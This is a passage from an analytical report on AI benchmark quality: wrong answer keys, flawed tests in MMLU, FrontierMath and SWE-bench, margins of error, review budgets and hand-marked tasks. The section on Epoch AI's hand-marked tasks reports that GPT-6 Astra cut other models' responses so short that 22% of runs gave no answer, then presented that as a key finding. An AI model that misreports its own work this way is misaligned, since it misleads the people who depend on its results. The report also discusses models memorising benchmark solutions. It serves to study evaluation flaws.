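| True accuracy | Score with 10% wrong keys | Failures caused by wrong keys |
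|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 12% |
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 80% | 72% | 36% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% |
| 98% | 88% | 85% |

This is why auditors usually start with the items that good models fail. In the physics sets that Ansari and colleagues re-graded, benchmark flaws accounted for 63% of the failures they audited. They found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol solved more than 90% of the corrected problems in each set at least once in four tries.

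Other kinds of test sets show the same concentration. VQA v2 consists of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) counts an official answer as disputed if at most three of the ten gave it. Answers were disputed for 13% of all the questions and 53% of those that every model failed. One official answer was "photoshop", which only one person had given.

*From Small to Large* (2026) compared twelve models on medical questions and used a model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the questions. The auditor saw each question and its answer key but none of the twelve models' answers. The researchers upheld its objections to 60 of the 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed (13%), and to at least 59 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed (55%).

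### MMLU

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper on the MMLU-Redux re-check, describes MMLU's original annotation procedure as under-documented, which makes errors hard to trace. Some errors are copying mistakes, such as MMLU recording C when the source gives B as the answer.

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models to look for more errors. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they put 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the one in the key.

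The key was wrong in 63 of those cases, and the other six are unresolved. In 61 of the 63, the models' shared answer was right. One of the remaining two questions had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an option that differed from both the key and the models' answer.

One question asks what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because GDP counts only domestic production.

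MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of the 63 wrong keys, so Yue and Vance found 29 new ones. But checking only the keys that all twelve models disagreed with would miss many errors. It would have missed 51 (60%) of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected among these questions.

Together, the two checks found 114 wrong keys, about 2% of the questions. If the MMLU-Redux experts had reviewed all 5,406 questions, the overlap method described earlier would put the total at about 158 (85 × 63 / 34), leaving 44 still to find. That estimate is probably too low, because experts and models are both more likely to find obvious errors.

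An error rate of 2% or 3% would lower a perfect model's score by two or three points. That matters when leading models score within a point or two of each other, but it would hardly change a comparison between a weak model and a strong one.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is much harder to check. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, but Epoch AI estimated at the original release that 7% were flawed. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) explains that this estimate covered serious ambiguities, wrong answer keys and faulty marking scripts. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

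People found more errors as models improved. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two problems from the fourth and hardest tier. One had a faulty marking program, and the other had an error in the question itself, so Epoch AI fixed the question and re-ran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. GPT-5.2 Pro got credit for both problems, which raised its score by about four percentage points because the tier had only 48 private problems.

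A systematic review followed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported on 11 May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that the institute believed most of the flags were valid. After human reviewers had gone through them, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the changes:

| Part of the set | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
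|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The total is six times the original estimate. Some of the corrections may have been minor, but even the third of problems in which the AI-assisted review reported fatal errors would be nearly five times the estimate.

#### Scores before and after

The correction raised scores a great deal. The next table compares published scores on the uncorrected set with those the formula predicts from each model's score on the corrected set. The corrected scores and two of the older ones come from *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied that draws partly on an unofficial leaderboard. GPT-5.5 Pro's older scores come from the website Tech Jack Solutions.

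| Model | Problems | Score before | Score after | Predicted score before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 87.7% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tier 4 | 40% | 78.0% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% | 45% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | Tier 4 | 48% | 75.6% | 47% |

The predictions are close for the first and last rows but too high for the other two. Tier 4 has so few problems that chance could explain much of that gap. The runs may also have used different settings.

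GPT-5.5 went from solving 17 of 48 private problems to about 30 of 41, a gain of roughly 13. Epoch AI had corrected only 12 problems in the whole tier, so the corrections would not quite explain the gain even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards. They probably explain most of it.

Scores from the two versions therefore shouldn't be compared as if only the model had changed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities", with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the lead. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts Fable 5 at 88% on Tier 4 and GPT-5.5 at about 75%. That 13-point lead is meaningful, but comparing Fable 5's 88% with GPT-5.5's 35% on the old version would make it look about four times as large.

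The errors had also misled Epoch AI. In October 2025, it found that at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%, at least once. It guessed that even with unlimited runs, those models would solve less than 70%. After allowing a cautious 10% for errors, Epoch AI concluded that the models probably couldn't solve about 20% of the problems.

Epoch AI later corrected or removed 43% of the problems in those tiers, the same share that no model had solved. The two groups can't have matched exactly, because models must have failed some sound problems too. But much of the apparent difficulty in 2025 probably came from errors in the problems.

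#### OpenAI's funding and access

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see most of it. Digital Applied reports that OpenAI had a verbal agreement not to train on the problems, and that several contributing mathematicians hadn't known about its funding or access. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of the uncorrected version, and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4 of that version, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions.

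Epoch AI withheld the rest partly to compare results. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the others. In Tier 4, it scored 25% on the problems OpenAI had and 55% on those OpenAI didn't have. Neither difference was statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had scored 18% and 50% on the same two parts of Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes that result as no evidence of over-fitting.

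The wrong keys provide another, weaker test. A model that had memorised the keys could have matched the wrong ones too, and so could have scored above the 57% limit for Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52%, which gives no sign that it had memorised many keys but doesn't rule out training on the problems.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI screened tasks strictly to produce SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Its staff first labelled 50 tasks and used them to test the developers they were recruiting. Each of 1,699 harvested tasks then went to three developers, who separately rated from 0 to 3 how badly the description left out necessary information and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure.

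The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for incomplete descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both faults, and a few had others. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one.

OpenAI admitted that the screening probably threw out some good tasks, and GPT-4o's scores suggest the same. About 31.7% of tasks passed the screening, and GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the final 500. If every discarded task had been impossible, it would have scored about 10.5% on the original set (31.7% of 33.2%). It actually scored 16%, which implies that it solved about 8% of the discarded tasks. This estimate is rough because the final 500 weren't a random sample of the tasks that passed.

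#### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on the set had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

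They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. Faults concentrate in such tasks, but people sometimes quote the figure as if it applied to the whole set. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Those tasks are unlikely to have tests that are too strict, because o3 kept passing them, but some could have tests that are too lax.

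With 82 impossible tasks, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best models then scored 80.9%, which left little room to measure improvement.

Some models could exceed that limit by remembering the software's history. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. From a score of 80.9% alone, we can't tell whether a model solved 97% of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones, or only about 89% of the sound tasks plus 31 faulty ones.

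OpenAI used GPT-5 to test how much of each task GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. It gave GPT-5 the task's description, original repair and tests, and 15 turns to prompt each model. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. When given only a task's identification number, Gemini could produce the new code and the line numbers where it belonged.

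OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro also takes its tasks from software repositories, but its tasks are longer and more realistic. Each one includes a list of requirements to give models more information about what the tests check. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

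In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of those tasks. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had two groups review the flagged tasks separately.

The first group consisted of AI agents that could run the tests, search the code and study how models had failed. This helped them judge whether a programmer could work out a requirement from nearby code or whether nobody could have guessed it. After several agents examined a task, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the set.

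In the second group, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task. They formed their own opinions from the description, tests and original repair before looking at the filter's analysis. Disagreements went on to further review. The engineers marked 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken.

In 74% of the cases where the agents named a fault, the engineers named the same kind. They differed most over lax tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Both groups checked only tasks that the filter had flagged, so any faults in the other 445 went uncounted.

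OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its February recommendation. It asked others to build new sets with tasks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. These developers can state every requirement and write tests that accept any correct solution, though each task would take closer to FrontierCode's 40 hours than to the time needed to harvest one.

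#### A score above the limit

SWE-Bench Pro differs from the earlier sets in one striking way. Its top score was higher than the formula allows.

| Set | Share known to be flawed | Highest fair score | High score before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 43% | 57% | 52% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16% | 84% | 80.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, agents' count | 27% | 73% | 80.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, engineers' count | 34% | 66% | 80.3% |

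With a pass rate of 80.3%, the model passed 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lax tests can account for about 69 of these, since a model can pass them with incomplete work. The remaining passes, at least 36, were on tasks that the engineers had marked as broken mainly for other reasons. By the agents' count, there were at least 26 such passes.

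The model may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or remembered them from training. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though less than in SWE-bench Verified. Some of the tasks may also have been unfair but not impossible. Whatever the reason, the 80.3% was not a reliable measure of how many tasks the model had properly solved.

### How lax tests push scores up

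Suppose a share λ of the items have tests so lax that every response passes, and a separate share ρ have wrong keys or impossible tests. The score is then

Score = (1 − ρ − λ)a + λ

If a test set marks 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right, a model with a true accuracy of 10% scores 18%, one at 50% scores 50%, and one at 90% scores 82%. The middle model's score is correct only because the two kinds of error cancel out. The errors raise the weakest model's score and lower the strongest model's, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 percentage points to 64.

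Even expensive reviews can miss tests that check too little. People spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands, and the developers also told an AI agent to try to cheat. For *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor then had Claude rate how well each task's tests covered the work. Claude gave 15 tasks a low rating, and Gabor agreed about 13 of them after checking by hand.

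To find such tasks, someone has to read successful attempts as well as failures, or write a bad solution on purpose, as FrontierCode did.

### When rankings survive

A set can give badly wrong scores and still put models in the right order. To see when, let g be the share of flawed items that a model passes anyway, whether by luck, memory or a mistake it shares with the author:

Score = (1 − ρ)a + ρg

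For two models, the difference in their scores is

(1 − ρ)(a₁ − a₂) + ρ(g₁ − g₂)

If both models pass the same share of the flawed items, the second part is zero. The better model still comes first, but its lead is multiplied by 1 − ρ. If the models pass different shares of the flawed items, the order can change.

Suppose 10% of the items have wrong answer keys and two models have true accuracies of 92% and 90%. If neither model matches any of the wrong keys, they score 82.8% and 81%. If the weaker model has seen some of the wrong keys in training and matches 20% of them, it gains two points and moves ahead with 83%.

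The ranking of models is therefore most reliable when their scores are far apart and the flaws affect them equally. In *From Small to Large*, removing the 125 flagged medical questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and changed the order of only two DeepSeek models, which had been tied. According to Digital Applied, Epoch AI found similar rankings on the two versions of FrontierMath.

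Even there, Google's AI co-mathematician and GPT-5.5 Pro switched places. Google's system led by 48% to 40% on the old Tier 4 and trailed by 75.6% to 78.0% on the new one. The switch is little evidence of which is better, because the new gap is only about one problem and Google's system ran without the usual computing limits in the earlier test. But it does show that the finding that rankings "broadly held" applies to groups of models and can't determine the order of two with similar scores.

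Grading errors are more likely to distort rankings, because they often penalise something that only some models do, such as writing $7.00 instead of $7. That may explain why DeepSeek-R1 rose so far in the rankings when other researchers revised GSM8K.

Flawed items also waste money. An item that every model fails can't help rank them. FrontierMath's first three tiers originally had 300 problems, of which 128 had errors. If no model could get credit for those, the set ranked models only as well as 172 sound problems would. In the earlier worked example, where a released item costs $1,200, the same error rate would raise the cost of a usable item to about $2,100.

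### Why the first checks missed so much

The four sets had different weaknesses, and more reviewers would have helped some of them much more than others.

MMLU took the least expertise to check. Anyone could have found the copying mistakes by comparing its answer keys with the original exams, though this would not have caught errors in the exams themselves. Even at one minute per question, comparing all of its roughly 16,000 questions would have taken about 270 hours, which is a lot for student volunteers but would have cost less than $7,000 at $25 an hour.

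For SWE-bench Verified, the quality of the original tasks mattered more than the quality of the checking. If all of the roughly 1,160 discarded tasks were flawed, and 16.4% of the 540 that passed were too, the reviewers would have caught 93% of the flawed tasks. But nearly three quarters of the original tasks would have been flawed, so the 7% of flawed tasks that the reviewers missed would still make up a sixth of those that passed.

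If the three developers worked independently, a 93% catch rate means each caught about 59% of the flaws. The true rate was probably lower, because some of the discarded tasks were fine. The developers had time to get to know each codebase but weren't necessarily experts in it, so they could easily miss a requirement that only its maintainers would recognise as arbitrary.

The checkers also had to imagine correct solutions that a test might reject. In 2024, the best systems solved only 20% of the original SWE-bench, and most failed attempts were presumably wrong. Better models have since produced many attempts that fix the described problem but still fail the tests, which makes unfair tests much easier to recognise. OpenAI says flaws are easier to detect now than even a short time ago.

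SWE-Bench Pro had the same problem with harvested tests. Its longer tasks probably made the problem worse, because a bigger change can be written in more ways and involves more details that the description might omit. Adding a list of requirements helps only if the list includes everything the tests check, and it doesn't fix tests that check too little.

The errors in FrontierMath are harder to explain, because mathematicians wrote its problems specifically for it and other mathematicians vetted them. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a random sample of 20 would contain two or fewer flawed problems only about once in 50 tries. So the low early estimate of 7% either came from a very small sample or, more likely, left out many errors that the reviewers failed to recognise.

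Having people solve the problems without seeing the answer keys would have caught more errors. At eight hours a problem and $100 an hour, solving all 350 once would have cost $280,000. The first models tested on FrontierMath were no substitute, because they solved fewer than 2% of the problems and their disagreement with a key was almost no evidence that the key was wrong. If 42% of the keys are wrong and a model solves 2% of the problems with correct keys, a mismatch between its answer and the key raises the chance that the key is wrong only from 42% to about 43%. If the model solves 87% of those problems, a mismatch raises the chance to 85%.

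## How cost limits the size and variety of a set

Even if every answer is correct, a small set can rank two models wrongly because its questions happen to suit one of them. Adding questions reduces this risk, but each one costs money that the builder could have spent on checking.

### How precise a score is

Statisticians treat the items in a set as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that somebody could have written. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the standard error is the typical gap between that score and the score it would get on the whole pool:

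√(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors. The table gives this margin in percentage points for sets discussed earlier.

| Set | Items | Margin at 50% | Margin at 75% | Margin at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, private problems | 41 | ±15.3 | ±13.3 | ±9.2 |
| Leipzig benchmark | 100 | ±9.8 | ±8.5 | ±5.9 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, private problems | 285 | ±5.8 | ±5.0 | ±3.5 |
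| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | ±4.4 | ±3.8 | ±2.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, public set | 2,500 | ±2.0 | ±1.7 | ±1.2 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items, so it costs about four times as much. At a score of 50%, a margin of ±10 points takes 96 items, which would cost about $115,000 at the $1,200 an item used in the earlier worked example. A margin of ±5 points would take 384 items and about $461,000, and ±1 point would take 9,604 items and about $11.5 million.

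GPT-5.5's score of about 75% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 is therefore compatible with scores from 62% to 88% on similar problems. The formula becomes unreliable near 0% and 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a Tier 4 score of 98% for the model of that name, and Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports 97.6%, which matches 40 problems out of 41. For that score, the formula would put the upper limit above 100%, while a method suited to extreme scores gives a range from about 87% to just under 100%.

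These margins matter to readers who want to know how a model would do on other questions of the same kind. For someone interested in just those 41 problems, the only uncertainty is whether the model would give the same answers again.

### Comparing two models

Comparing two models on the same items is more precise than their separate margins of error suggest. If a set happens to contain many easy items, both models score higher, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shared increase.

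Suppose model A solves 375 of 500 items and model B solves 350. If they had taken separate tests of 500 items, the margin on A's five-point lead would be ±5.5, so the lead could be luck. But suppose they took the same test, and both solved 325 items, A alone solved 50 and B alone solved 25. If b and c are the numbers that only one model solved, the standard error of the lead is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

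Here it is 1.7 points and the margin is ±3.4, so A is probably better. This gain requires item-by-item results for both models but no new items. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), evaluators usually publish only a single accuracy figure.

Some comparisons remain inconclusive even when both models answer the same problems. Claude Fable 5's 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 on Tier 4 amounts to about five problems. In the best case for Fable 5, it solved everything that GPT-5.5 solved and five more. If the two models were equally good and disagreed on five problems, all five would favour the same model one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. That is decent evidence for Fable 5, but it doesn't meet the usual 5% standard.

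Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how many questions a builder should commission. A set needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This example assumes that evaluators know each model's exact chance of solving each question. In practice, they often ask each question only once, and a model may solve a question on one try and fail it on the next. With Miller's figures for that variation, the same test would need about 3,900 questions if each model answered each question once, and about 1,260 if it answered each ten times.

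If each item costs $1,200 to write and review, asking every question ten times would save over $3 million by reducing the number of items needed. The extra answers cost very little by comparison when the questions are short, but they can be expensive for long tasks. Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models on tasks such as web navigation and programming, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. Repeating every attempt so that each task was tried eight times would cost about $320,000.

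### Related items count for less

The formulas assume that items are independent. A reading test with 16 questions about one passage breaks this assumption, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong.

Miller measured the effect on three sets using Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error was about three times what the simple formula gives, so it was only as precise as roughly 1,000 independent questions. MGSM has 2,500 questions, which are 250 school mathematics problems each given in ten languages, and it was as precise as about 700 independent questions. For RACE-H, another reading test, the correction to the standard error was only 10%.

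If items come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between scores within a group, a rough rule is

Effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

*Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions in 136 families of four. If the correlation between questions in the same family were 0.5, the set would be worth about 218 independent questions. Variants are much cheaper to write than new questions, so they may still be worthwhile, but treating all 544 as independent would overstate the precision of the results. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are probably also worth fewer than 500 independent tasks, since they come from only 12 software projects.

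### More items or more checking

Suppose a builder has $100,000. Writing an item costs $300 and each review costs $100. A fifth of drafts have flaws that make every model fail. Each reviewer independently catches half of the remaining flaws, and authors repair the caught flaws for free. The model under test can solve 80% of sound items.

With k reviews per item, the builder can afford 100,000 / (300 + 100k) items. By the earlier formula for surviving flaws, a share 0.2 × (1/2)^k of them will still be flawed. The score is then wrong in two ways. Flaws pull it below 80%, and the choice of items moves it up or down at random. The usual way to combine the two is

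Total error = √((points lost to flaws)² + (standard error)²)

The last column repeats the calculation for the earlier case in which a quarter of all flaws are invisible to every reviewer.

| Reviews per item | Items | Expected score | Standard error | Total error | Total error with invisible flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333 | 64.0% | 2.6 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 1 | 250 | 72.0% | 2.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
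| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 167 | 78.0% | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 143 | 79.0% | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 125 | 79.5% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 111 | 79.8% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.7 |

The best choice is about four reviews per item and 143 items, though anything from three to six reviews is nearly as good. Without review, the error would still be 16 points on a budget of $1 million, because writing 3,333 items would make the estimate more precise without removing its bias. Humanity's Last Exam has a similar problem. Its 2,500 questions give a margin of at most ±2 points, but its organisers estimate that experts dispute 15.4% of the answers.

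The assumption of independent reviewers matters a great deal. If they share blind spots, the best possible error rises from 3.6 points to 5.5.

The best number of reviews also depends on the strength of the model. Two are enough for a model that can solve only 20% of sound items, because it loses few points to flaws, but five or six are best for a model that can solve 95%. A builder who plans for current models will therefore tend to check too little for later ones. Free repair has a fairly small effect. If the builder had to throw away every draft in which a reviewer found a flaw, the error with four reviews would rise only to 4.0 points.

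How much review is best depends on the purpose of the set. Flaws that make every model fail don't change the order of two models, so if all flaws were of this kind, a set's power to rank models would depend only on its number of sound items. Spending nothing on review leaves 267 sound items, against 141 with four reviews, so the unchecked set would rank models better. Skipping review is risky, though, because some flaws penalise only certain models. Nobody could use the resulting score to decide whether a model is safe or can do a job, either.

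### Contributors write what they know

Adding items makes a score a better measure only if they cover the ability the set is meant to test. Stump and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label the Leipzig questions by research area and then checked the labels. The labels can overlap.

| Research area | Questions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Algebraic geometry | 36 |
| Algebraic combinatorics | 22 |
| Matroid theory | 18 |
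| Number theory | 3 |
| Analysis | 3 |
| Probability theory | 1 |
| Theoretical computer science | 1 |

The idea for the benchmark came up at a combinatorics meeting, and the three organisers led the invitations, so it isn't surprising that the questions lean towards algebraic geometry and combinatorics. A score on the set is informative about those two fields but doesn't show much about probability, where a model can only get 0 or 100%.

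Covering all 25 labelled areas properly would be expensive. A margin of error of ±10 points in each would take about 100 questions per area, or 2,500 in all if no question belonged to more than one area. At the earlier estimate of $84,000 of workshop time per 100 questions, that would be $2.1 million of mathematicians' time. The organisers would also have to find probabilists and number theorists willing to give that time, and reviewers who could check their work.

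Checking can narrow a set further, as when *HLE-Verified* repaired questions in only five fields.

### How benchmarks choose their items

Most builders don't choose their items at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, with a focus on construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability a test claims to measure. A test of "reasoning" has low construct validity if models can pass it by remembering facts.

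One review of benchmarks started with 46,114 papers from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search and screening by GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522, of which 29 specialists kept 445. The specialists recorded how the items in each benchmark had been chosen. Many benchmarks used more than one method.

| Method | What it means | Used at all | Only method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Defining the range of possible tasks and picking items deliberately | 55.2% | 17.5% |
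| Criterion | Keeping items that meet stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | Taking whatever is readily available | About 39% | 12.3% |
| Random | Defining the range of possible tasks and drawing from it by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The standard-error formula assumes that items are chosen at random. Most of these sets chose items in other ways, so the margin of error leaves out any error from a lopsided choice of items. Only 16% of authors used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

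Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators, as an example of convenience sampling. The competition's question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a test set built from AIME questions can't show how well a model handles larger numbers, no matter how many questions it includes.

Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, in which the builder divides the subject into parts and samples from each. They argue that a small, well-designed set can be more valid than a large one and cheaper to run. The sampling advice is hard to follow literally for hand-written questions, because there are no existing questions to sample from. But a builder can decide in advance how many questions each area should have and recruit writers to match, which costs more than inviting colleagues and taking what they send.

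The percentages are approximate. When two specialists coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

### Answers that a program can mark

Grading also restricts variety. FrontierMath requires the model to submit a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula, and a program checks the answer. The Leipzig guidelines ruled out answers that were proofs or statements of necessary or sufficient conditions.

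Both sets therefore leave out much of what mathematicians do. A model can reach the right number by spotting a pattern in small cases, without being able to prove that the pattern always holds. The question writer can reduce this risk by making the answer hard to guess, but a program that checks only the number can't determine whether the model had an argument for it.

This preference for short answers is widespread. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks scored at least some items by exact matching, which requires a response to match the answer key, and 40.7% used only exact matching. Only 13% used human ratings, and 1.8% (eight benchmarks) relied on them alone. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

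RAND, a policy research organisation, says expert grading is expensive and slow, which limits the evaluation of models at scale, and finds that traditional automatic measures fail on open-ended tasks. A builder pays once to write an item but pays to mark every attempt by every model. Testing six models once each on 500 items produces 3,000 responses. If an expert needs an hour to mark each response, at $100 an hour, marking costs $300,000, and every later model adds $50,000.

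People who mark by hand therefore tend to use few tasks. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic tests with manual review of models' code on 18 programming tasks from two open-source projects. With 18 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the margin of error is ±23 percentage points.

Epoch AI suggests using judges who already assess human work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' proofs. Models could also submit papers to law reviews or enter short-story competitions. This saves the builder the work of designing a marking scheme, although somebody still has to do the marking. But the Olympiad has only six problems a year, far too few to separate two models of similar strength.

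### Tasks marked by hand

Epoch AI has tried open-ended marking by giving models jobs its staff do regularly and having the staff judge the results as they would a colleague's. The first full round, in October 2026, had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each of six models got roughly the context a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task.

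Each task had a rubric of what the institute expects from an employee. The two best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing anyone, since they may have met the easier requirements. The institute would have rejected or sent back all the work if a person had submitted it.

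Some of the failures would be hard to catch with a short answer key. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' responses so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of the institute's style.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the institute's index of benchmark scores. Hand marking may therefore reveal differences that don't show up in automatically graded sets.

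Epoch AI hasn't published how many hours this took, but Hong and colleagues say it takes more work than most standard benchmarks. The October round produced 66 pieces of work to assess, including research reports and working data tools. If each took two hours to mark at $100 an hour, the total would be $13,200, or $1,200 for each of the 11 tasks.

A set that costs this much still gives only a rough estimate of a model's average score. Suppose a model's scores on individual tasks typically differ from its average by 25 points. With 11 tasks, the margin on the average is about ±15 points. If the November round was of similar size, some of the 17-point gap could be due to chance. The tasks also all come from one research institute, so they are no more varied in origin than the Leipzig questions. A hospital or a law firm would learn more by marking a model's answers to tasks from its own work.

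### Choosing fewer, more informative items

If evaluators can afford to run or mark only some of the items, they can choose the ones that best separate models. An item that every model solves is useless for this, as is one that every model fails. Item response theory, which test designers developed for school and college exams, makes the idea precise. In its simplest form, a model has an ability θ, an item has a difficulty b, and the chance of a right answer is

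p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

If a model has probability p of solving an item, the information the item gives about the model's ability is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. An item at 50% gives almost three times as much information as one the model has a 90% chance of solving, and about 25 times as much as one it has a 99% chance of solving.

Stanford's *Evaluating AI language models just got more effective and efficient* describes a system that uses this theory to pick questions of suitable difficulty for each model. In its developers' tests on 22 datasets and 172 models, the system cut the cost of evaluation by half, and in some cases by more than 80%. Hugging Face cites researchers who cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated the full score with an error of about 2%.

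MMLU could be cut this far mostly because it had many more questions than a rough overall score requires. For a model that scores 50% on the full set, a score from 100 random questions would be off by about four points on average, and a score from 400 would be off by about two. If the 2% is also an average, the carefully selected questions were about as accurate as 400 random ones.

Selecting a subset of tasks also saves much less when the tasks are long. Hugging Face reports that keeping only tasks with a pass rate of 30% to 70% in earlier attempts shrank agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5, with little change in the rankings.

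Cutting a set down to 100 questions also doesn't save much on writing, because somebody had to write all 14,000 and run many models on them before anyone could tell which 100 to keep. A builder of a new set could still use the idea to save on checking, by running unreviewed draft questions on several models and paying experts to review only those that some models solve and others fail. But this would drop the hardest sound questions along with the broken ones, since every model fails both.

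## How long a hand-built set stays useful

A hand-built set can stop being useful because the best models score close to the maximum on it (saturation) or because its items end up in the models' training data (contamination). Contamination raises scores, so it can make a set saturate sooner. But even a set that has never leaked will saturate once models get good enough.

Either way, the builder can spread the cost over the time the set was in use:

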